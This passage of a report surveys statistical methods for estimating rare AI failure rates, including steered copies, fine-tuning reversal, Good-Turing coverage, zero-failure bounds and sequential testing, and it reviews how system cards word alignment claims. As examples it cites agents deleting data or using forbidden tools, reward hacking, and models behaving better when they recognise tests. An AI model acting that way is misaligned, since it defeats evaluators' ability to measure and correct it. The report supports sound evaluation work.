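Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the altered copy does so 20% of the time. Among 500 outputs from the copy, about 100 will be harmful. If the copy makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, each has a weight of 0.01% / 20%, or 0.0005, and the estimated rate for the original model is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.01%. A random sample of 500 outputs from the original would probably have contained no harmful answers.

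Angell and colleagues create the copy by activation steering. They average the model's internal activity separately on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference between the two averages while the model writes. They search for settings that keep the copy's answers close to the original model's own harmful answers. The method used 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than random sampling to reach matching estimates.

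Much rarer events require changing the model more. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly adjust the weights of a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. The adjustment needs only a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, so it works without examples of the event. For events with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method needed on average over 800 times less computation than random sampling, including the computation used to train the copy.

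In those events, a chosen token appeared in an output of up to 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues used them because they could calculate the true probabilities independently, even at one in a billion. Checking an estimate for real misconduct that rare, to within 10%, would take about 100 billion ordinary outputs. Training also takes too much computation for the method to be worthwhile for more common events. When the event was three words in a set order, the method used more computation than random sampling at a probability of about 1 in 10,000, but only one thirty-fifth as much at about one in a million.

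Fine-tuning gives evaluators another way to make failures common. For Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, the starting point is two versions of a model, before and after safety training. ALE reverses the change between them and exaggerates it:

log p_α(u) = log p₀(u) + α · [log p₀(u) − log p₋₁(u)] − log Z.

Here u is a possible next token, p₀ is the model before training, and p₋₁ is the model after training. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α = −1 gives the trained model, and raising α above 0 usually makes the failure more common.

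In one test, the model had to compare two secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison took. Fine-tuning had made the insecure answer rare, but at α = 4.5 it appeared in 124 of 1,024 outputs. The token probabilities of those 124 failures also show how quickly the failure rate falls as α decreases. If the logarithm of the rate fell by 1.6 per step, the rate would drop from 12% to about 0.002% over the 5.5 steps back to the trained model. If it fell by 1.8 per step, the final rate would be only a third as high, so a small error in the slope can change the estimate substantially.

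In 37 of 41 test cases, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count, for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Each estimate needed about 1,000 labelled outputs, plus unlabelled ones to choose α, while a direct count can require hundreds of thousands of labelled outputs.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the original model rather than an altered copy. They pause it while it is writing and group its unfinished outputs by how likely they seem to lead to the event. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished outputs look risky, and each output has a weight of 0.001. The method could replace the 10 with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002, and randomly reduce the other 990 to 500, each with a weight of 0.00198. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the final estimate is correct on average.

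On one prompt, which led a small model to write a toxic story in about 1 of every 80,000 attempts, the best grouping was only about twice as efficient as random sampling. Grouping by a toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient, because an unfinished story often shows no sign that it will become toxic.

### Failures that the sample misses

An altered copy of a model may fail in only some of the ways the original does. Suppose the original leaks a password either by quoting it or by saving it to a public file, each with probability 1 in 20,000. If the altered copy often quotes the password but almost never saves it, the estimate will usually be half the true rate, and testers will not be able to tell from the sample that it is too low.

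Reichherzer and colleagues measured a much larger error. On one programming task, the trained model wrote insecure code about once in 8,300 outputs. Reweighting the amplified outputs gave a rate of about one in 640,000, because they included none of the insecure programs that the trained model wrote. The estimate's 95% interval was fairly narrow and far below the true rate. ALE's extrapolation overestimated the rate by only 31%, since it uses the trend in the failure rate instead of reweighting individual programs.

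Extrapolation can also be inaccurate. It overestimated the failure rate on the same task by a factor of 5 for a version of the same model from earlier in its fine-tuning. On another programming task, it underestimated the rate by a factor of 8. Reweighting was usually more accurate when the amplified outputs contained nearly all the types of failure that the trained model produced. Evaluators can calculate both estimates from the same outputs and treat a large gap as a warning, but agreement doesn't prove that they have found every type of failure.

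Common statistical checks don't solve this problem. The effective sample size, for example, falls when a few outputs have much larger weights than the rest. But Yang and colleagues warn that it can be high even when the sample misses whole groups of failures, because the missing outputs don't enter the calculation. Evaluators should also look for failures in other ways, such as category search, and check whether the altered copy produces the ones they find.

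Weighted ensembles are less vulnerable when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues ran several methods with a strict toxicity threshold, then reused the outputs with a looser one. Angell and colleagues' steering method underestimated the failure rate under the looser threshold by 58%, because its copy had concentrated on the original type of failure. The weighted ensembles were off by 1% to 14%.

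### Conversations and agent runs

The 2026 methods sample different things, and their efficiency gains are not directly comparable. Some gains are measured in outputs and others in computation, and they tend to be larger for rarer events.

| Study | What it samples | Tested on | Reported saving over random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | outputs of a steered copy | single questions, five small models | 10–20 times fewer outputs |
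| Yang and colleagues | outputs of a retrained copy | up to 50 tokens, two small models | over 800 times less computation for the rarest events |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | outputs with the fine-tuning reversed | short code, one model | about 1,000 labelled outputs instead of up to hundreds of thousands |
| Liu and colleagues | unfinished outputs of the original model | stories and harmful questions, three models | about 2 times at best |
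| Kim and colleagues | versions of a maths problem | nine templates, three models | up to 156 times fewer tests, usually below 20 |

The tests in these five studies and the forecasts by Jones and colleagues all use single prompts, not conversations or agent runs. A developer therefore has no direct evidence that any of these methods can estimate how often an agent deletes data after six hours of work.

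Angell and colleagues do give a formula for conversations, which they have not tested. A simulated user talks to the altered copy, and the weight of the conversation is the product, over all turns, of

p(reply) / q(reply),

where p is the reply's probability under the original model and q its probability under the copy. The user's messages don't appear in the weight, because the same simulated user would write them in either case. This avoids the problem of the unknown P, but the estimate then describes conversations with that simulated user, not with real people.

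The weights also become more uneven as a conversation gets longer. Suppose the ratio for each reply is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. After 20 replies, the effective sample size of 1,000 conversations is only about 12. For an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls, a copy would have to differ very little from the original at most steps, and it might then not misbehave much more often than the original.

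Most of these methods also require running a version of the model that misbehaves on purpose, which evaluators can't safely do with an agent on live systems. For agent work, they usually have to run the original model in many contexts, weight the results by category, and report only an upper limit on the failure rate where they see no failures.

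## What may be claimed about coverage

An upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the contexts the test set covers. But evaluators use "coverage" for several different quantities, and a test set can score high on one and low on another.

### Five measures of coverage

The agent in the covering-array example has an approved tool that works or fails, permission that is read only or write, and a user who is present or absent, which makes eight strata. Suppose 85% of its use falls in the stratum with a working tool, write permission and a user present, and that its only misbehavior is using a forbidden tool whenever the approved one fails.

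One team runs the four tests in that array, with the same bug to fix each time. Another runs 1,000 sessions on a wide range of tasks, all in the most common stratum.

| Measure of coverage | Four-test array | 1,000 ordinary sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Strata with at least one case | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Pairs of levels tested | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Spread in an embedding space | narrow | wide |
| Share of use in the strata reached | at most 15% | 85% |
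| Kinds of failure found | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The first team could truthfully claim to have covered every pair, although it never tested the situation in which the agent does most of its work. The second team could claim to have covered 85% of use, but it missed the agent's only misbehaviour.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Evaluators can use embeddings to measure how spread out the test cases are, for example by taking the average distance between them. This is a good way to detect near-duplicates, but two sessions that differ only in the agent's permissions may have almost identical embeddings, even though permissions determine which failures are possible.

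The share of use covered is the most relevant measure for estimating how often a model fails, but it is easy to inflate. By the table's method of counting, a single session in the most common stratum would also have covered 85% of use.

Nobody knows how many kinds of failure a real model has, so evaluators can count the kinds they have found but can't calculate what share of the total that is. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a forest survey missed, and one of their standard methods also works for contexts.

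### Estimating the use that a sample missed

The Good-Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953, can be used to estimate the share of traffic that belongs to types missing from a random sample. It is the number of types that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size. Suppose evaluators randomly sample 10,000 conversations and sort them into types, such as "long tax question with an attached file". If 120 types appear exactly once, the estimated share is 120/10,000, or 1.2%.

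The reason is that a conversation picked at random from the sample has a 1.2% chance of being the only one of its type, in which case the other 9,999 conversations would have missed that type. A new conversation has nearly the same chance of being of a type that the full sample missed.

The estimate has a guaranteed margin of error, but a wide one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a result by McAllester and Ortiz that, for n samples, the error is at most

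1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − γ. For 10,000 conversations and 95% confidence, this is about 5 percentage points, so the guarantee allows the unseen share to be as high as 6.3%. The typical error is much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of types. Evaluators who want a guaranteed margin of half a point would need about a million conversations.

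In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this method to software testing. He ran a fuzzer, a program that tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs, on a library for reading images. His "species" were the different paths an input can take through the program. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found about 4,900 paths, 447 of them only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After another 12 hours, it was less than 1 in a million.

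Böhme also estimated the total number of paths from the number seen once or twice. By this estimate, the fuzzer had found only 78% of all paths after 12 hours, although those paths accounted for 99.9993% of the inputs it was generating. The estimate of the total was also less reliable. It fell from about 6,400 paths at that point to 5,408 after a week, so the true share at 12 hours was probably closer to 91%. Evaluators should therefore be more cautious about claims to have found most kinds of failure than about claims to have covered most use.

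Böhme's estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer could generate, and the same restriction applies to alignment tests. If an auditor writes the 10,000 conversations, the 1.2% is the chance that the auditor's next conversation will be of a new type. It may be a poor estimate of the chance that a user's next conversation will be.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that if a campaign has exposed no errors, the Good-Turing estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, because any error would be something new. This reasoning works for language models if evaluators count a failed conversation as a separate type. In this example it gives a limit of 1.2%, but counting failures directly gives a much lower one.

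### How finely to divide the types

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. Evaluators could sort the same 10,000 conversations in three ways:

| Basis for the types | Types seen exactly once | Estimated unseen use |
|---|---|---|
| 20 broad topics | 0 | 0% |
| Topic, length, tools and permissions | 120 | 1.2% |
| Exact wording | 9,900 | 99% |

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found that each time they divided data from wearable sensors more finely, a larger share of use fell in types with too few examples. They first divided the data by activity, which gave 14 types, and then added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, which gave 44 and then 78. At a still finer level, about 95% of use was in types with fewer than five examples. The figure was the same for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

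Pal and colleagues take this match as evidence that the problem is general. The evidence is weak, because they chose how finely to divide each dataset and 275 admissions are very few for so many possible diagnoses. They also estimated each type's share from its count in the sample, which gives a type that never appeared a share of zero. Their figures therefore measure only how thinly the data cover the observed types.

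Grouping by wording usually exaggerates the unseen share. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that this counts paraphrases as separate types, which increases the number of types seen once, and treats the resulting estimates as upper bounds. Grouping by broad topic tends to understate the unseen share, because it hides differences that matter. Evaluators should define types by features that change the model's behaviour, as they would for strata, and publish the estimate at two or more levels of detail. A claim to have covered 98.8% of use means little without the definition of a type.

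### What zero failures rule out

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each of n independent tests. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. After 10,000 tests without a failure, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. The true rate may be far lower or close to the limit. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, a rate of 0.03% would mean about 788,000 failures a day.

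This calculation assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches a share r of them, the tests put an upper limit on r · p rather than on p, and the upper limit on p becomes 3/(r · n). With a judge that catches 60% of failures, 10,000 tests in which it finds none give a limit of 0.05%.

Evaluators also have to estimate r. If the judge caught 30 of 50 known failures, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 46%, which would raise the limit to 0.065%. If those 50 failures were unusually obvious, the judge's sensitivity in the real test could be lower still.

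| Clean tests | Upper limit, perfect judge | Upper limit, judge catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.005% |

A low overall limit can hide a very weak result in one stratum. In the four-stratum product, a proportional sample of 10,000 includes only 10 long unattended tasks. If none of them fails, evaluators can rule out only failure rates above 26% in that stratum.

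### OpenAI's threshold for new misbehaviour

The formula 3/n applies to a misbehaviour that evaluators have already defined. The threshold of about 0.003% mentioned earlier applies to kinds that nobody had listed. To calculate it, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 responses, and that there were at most ten new kinds. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any that was at or above the threshold.

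Dividing the 5% among ten kinds leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is the lowest rate θ at which

P(fewer than 10 sightings in 700,000 responses) ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005.

A misbehaviour that appears 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The threshold is therefore 20/700,000, or 0.00286%. That is almost seven times the limit that 3/n gives for a single known misbehaviour. Most of the increase comes from requiring ten sightings instead of one.

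The result depends on these assumptions:

- The responses are independent random draws from the traffic in question, which was ChatGPT traffic from 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4's release, with the exclusions described earlier.
- The audit notices every new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times.
- There are no more than ten new kinds.

The limit on the number of kinds has little effect on the threshold, which would rise only to about 0.0034% if there could be 100 kinds instead of ten. The audit's sensitivity matters much more. If the audit recognised only a quarter of cases and still needed to recognise ten, the threshold would be about 0.011%, four times the original threshold. At GPT-5.4's rate, calculator hacking, the audit's one known success, would appear about 246 times in 700,000 responses, far more than ten.

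The threshold also applies to each kind of misbehaviour separately, so ten new kinds just below it would together affect up to 0.029% of responses. Evaluators who divide misbehaviour more finely will have more kinds below the threshold.

### Deciding when to stop testing

A developer who keeps testing until the results look good can't use these formulas without a correction. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of sessions. A developer tests it in batches of 3,000 sessions, stops after the first batch with no failures, and reports a failure rate below 0.1%. Each batch has only a 5% chance of having no failures, but there is a 51% chance that at least one of the first 14 will have none.

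Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive a limit on the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. The limit is on the total probability across all such kinds, rather than a separate limit for each, and it remains valid whenever the developer stops testing. Developers can choose which failures count as new, such as those that none of their existing fixes would prevent.

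The method treats testing as a series of bets. To test a limit of u = 0.1%, it uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and, before each test, bets half of their current money that no new kind of failure will appear. If none appears, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + 0.5u, or 1.0005, while a new kind of failure roughly halves it.

As long as the chance of a new kind appearing is at least 0.1%, the bets are not profitable on average, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the gambler does reach 20, the developer can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind is now below 0.1%. Reaching 20 takes about 6,000 tests if no new kind appears, and each new kind adds about 1,400 tests. The full method averages over different bet sizes and starts new bets at every step, because the chance of a new kind falls as testing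 reveals more of them.

On a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, Li and colleagues obtained limits that were lower with their method than with the Good-Turing estimate corrected for repeated checks. They also extended the method to imperfect automated judges and to tests whose mix of tasks differs from deployment. But the basic guarantee assumes a fixed distribution of tasks and covers only the system that the developer tested. If the developer retrains the model to fix a failure, the earlier tests describe an older model, and the developer needs a separate reason to count them.

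### From clean tests to "aligned in use"

Suppose a company reports that its model passed 10,000 tests without a failure and concludes that the model is aligned in use. The argument needs at least five premises:

1. The tested contexts are representative of use.
2. The test cases are independent.
3. The judge would have detected failures.
4. Use will stay the same.
5. The model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

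If all five hold, the failure rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The limit can be much higher if even one is false:

| False premise | Example | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Representative contexts | the tests leave out business accounts, which are 5% of use | 5.03%, since the tests set no limit for those accounts |
| Independent cases | the tests are five versions each of 2,000 scenarios, and the versions always pass or fail together | 0.15% |
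| Sensitive judge | the judge misses 40% of failures | 0.05% |
| Stable use | long unattended tasks, with only 10 of the 10,000 tests, grow from 0.1% to 1% of use | 0.26% |
| Unchanged behaviour | the model recognises 99% of the tests and always behaves well in those | 3%, since only 100 tests are informative |

Evaluators can check each premise. They can compare the sample with usage records, count scenarios rather than runs, and plant known failures to test the judge. They have to keep sampling after release to check whether use has changed. The premise about behaviour under test is the hardest to check, for the reasons given earlier, but replaying real conversations makes it more plausible.

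A company might argue that its tests are harder than ordinary use, so a clean result is stronger evidence than a random sample would provide. This is a good argument if the tests are harder in the relevant way. A model that never reveals an address under pressure from a skilled attacker will probably not reveal one to a customer who asks once. But the attacker's messages may make the model more cautious, and it could still reveal an address when an order system returns two customers' records at once, because nothing there prompts caution. Evaluators can check for this by also running a random sample of ordinary cases.

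Even if every premise holds, the company can conclude only that certain defined failures are rare. To call the model aligned, it would also have to argue that the judge looked for every misbehaviour that matters, and that the remaining failures are tolerable at the highest rate the tests can't rule out. A failure rate of up to 0.03% may be tolerable when the failure is a needless apology, but not when it is deleting backups.

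### What audits of benchmarks have found

Many published benchmarks don't meet the first of these premises. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 12.3% used only convenience sampling, and another 27.0% used it in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

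Convenience sampling can exclude the cases that are difficult for a model. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that doesn't allow calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

The review probably makes benchmarks look better than they are for estimating failure rates in use. "Random sampling" here means drawing items at random from a defined space of tasks, such as a collection of scientific papers, which need not resemble what users ask. Only about 8% of the benchmarks concern alignment, and agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper was only moderate. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to common practice and don't describe alignment tests in particular.

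As part of the case for their HAAF framework, Qi and colleagues rated what seven benchmarks test on eight dimensions. Three of these concern the conditions of deployment: operational constraints, social context and the severity of consequences. No benchmark has any of these three as a main target. Two partly test operational constraints, two partly test severity, and none tests social context. However, the ratings are the researchers' own qualitative judgements of a small selection. Several of the benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, measure whether an agent can do a task, so it is not surprising that they don't test social context.

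Vishwarupe and colleagues used a more careful procedure. Two trained coders who did not write the paper independently scored 16 benchmarks against eight written criteria and agreed closely. None of the benchmarks measured whether a model helps users check its answers, for example by citing sources or stating its uncertainty. Among the 11 benchmarks in the main audit, only τ-bench received even partial credit for measuring whether users can steer how the model reaches an answer.

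The same audit found that real user data don't guarantee broad coverage. Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models, received partial credit on four of the eight criteria. Arena-Hard, which uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, received partial credit on only one. The filtering and scoring changed what the benchmark measured.

Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that a claim should match the level of its evidence. The levels are the trained model, its responses to fixed inputs, its interactions with users, and its deployment within an organisation. Most benchmarks provide evidence about responses, while companies and regulators usually want to know about deployment. The audit shows which properties benchmarks score but doesn't measure how much of real use the test cases represent, so a benchmark could satisfy all eight criteria and still sample the model's users badly.

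### Wording in system cards and the EU code

Recent system cards often make narrower claims than "aligned in use". In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". The company's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on its automated audit, the model showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5. Both statements compare models on a named test, without estimating how often they fail in use. Readers may remember only "most aligned model", so anyone who repeats the claim should also name the audit.

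The September card reports that a version of Mythos 5.1 trained to be purely helpful scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its maximum useful score and used simulated people as targets. That caution is reasonable, but it should also apply to good results, since a reassuring score is weaker evidence when the users are simulated.

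The third-party summary *Automated Behavioral Audit* calls Anthropic's audit a "broad-coverage" evaluation. The audit's many handwritten scenarios and roughly 30 scored dimensions support a claim of breadth, but they don't show what share of use the scenarios represent.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises an earlier card for stating its limits honestly but argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. The paper raises concerns that the card underestimates evaluation awareness, that monitors miss reasoning the model doesn't write down, and that most of the evaluators come from the same model family. These criticisms concern the premises that behaviour is unchanged and that the judge is sensitive. The paper acknowledges that they don't show Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

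OpenAI's claim about new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 traffic is more precise than these comparisons. It specifies a population, a period and a maximum rate, so readers can challenge each assumption. It is also stronger and therefore easier to get wrong.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the testing requirements in an appendix to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign the code must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities and must minimise deception by the model during testing. Their methods must match both the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use. These requirements address both the worst case and ordinary use, but the summary mentions no minimum share of use that tests must cover.

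The safety chapter of the code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to providers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm, not to the AI systems that others build with them. Although the chapter includes a principle of assessing risks in context, a provider could follow it carefully and still have little evidence about a hospital's version of its model, with different tools and safeguards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must submit a report before release that documents the model's behaviour, the risk analysis and any external evaluations. Regulators could use that report to ask for the population, sample size and judge's sensitivity behind each claim.

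### Statements from weakest to strongest

Suppose a company wants to describe how often its coding agent deletes data without permission. It could make any of the following statements, in roughly increasing order of strength:

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "We saw no unauthorised deletions in 10,000 test sessions." | a description of the sessions and the judge |
| "We tested at least 60 sessions in each of 20 strata." | definitions of the strata and the actual counts |
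| "In these scenarios, the new model deletes data without permission less often than the old one." | the same scenarios, auditor and judge for both models, with a margin of error |
| "The types of context in our sample account for about 98.8% of August's sessions." | a random sample of those sessions, a definition of a type, and the number of types seen once |
| "If the new model had handled August's sessions, it would have made unauthorised deletions in fewer than 0.05% of them, with 95% confidence." | 10,000 independent, realistic simulations of randomly chosen sessions without a detected failure, a judge known to catch at least 60%, and evidence that the model behaves the same way under test |
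| "The rate would stay below 1% whatever the mix of our 20 strata, with 95% confidence." | the same quality of evidence, with 1,000 clean sessions in every stratum |
| "Fewer than 0.05% of sessions will contain an unauthorised deletion over the next three months." | evidence for the August claim, a reason to expect stable use within each stratum as well as between them, and a record of accurate forecasts |
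| "No serious misbehaviour of any kind, known or unknown, will affect more than 0.003% of sessions." | hundreds of thousands of sessions, an open-ended audit with proven sensitivity to rare misbehaviour, and a reason to expect stable use |
| "The agent is aligned in use." | all of the above, plus evidence about contexts that nobody has sampled and failures too rare to measure |

The company makes 20 claims at once, one for each stratum, and the 1% limit in the table allows for this. The company divides its 5% chance of error among the claims, as OpenAI divided its own among ten kinds of misbehaviour. The limit holds for any mix of strata but can fail if the contexts within a stratum change.

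More tests of the same kind can't establish the last statement. For the most serious failures, the company can often make a more useful claim about the agent's permissions. For example, engineers can check directly that the agent has no write access to backups, without relying on a sample of conversations. They still have to test whether the agent can get around the restriction.
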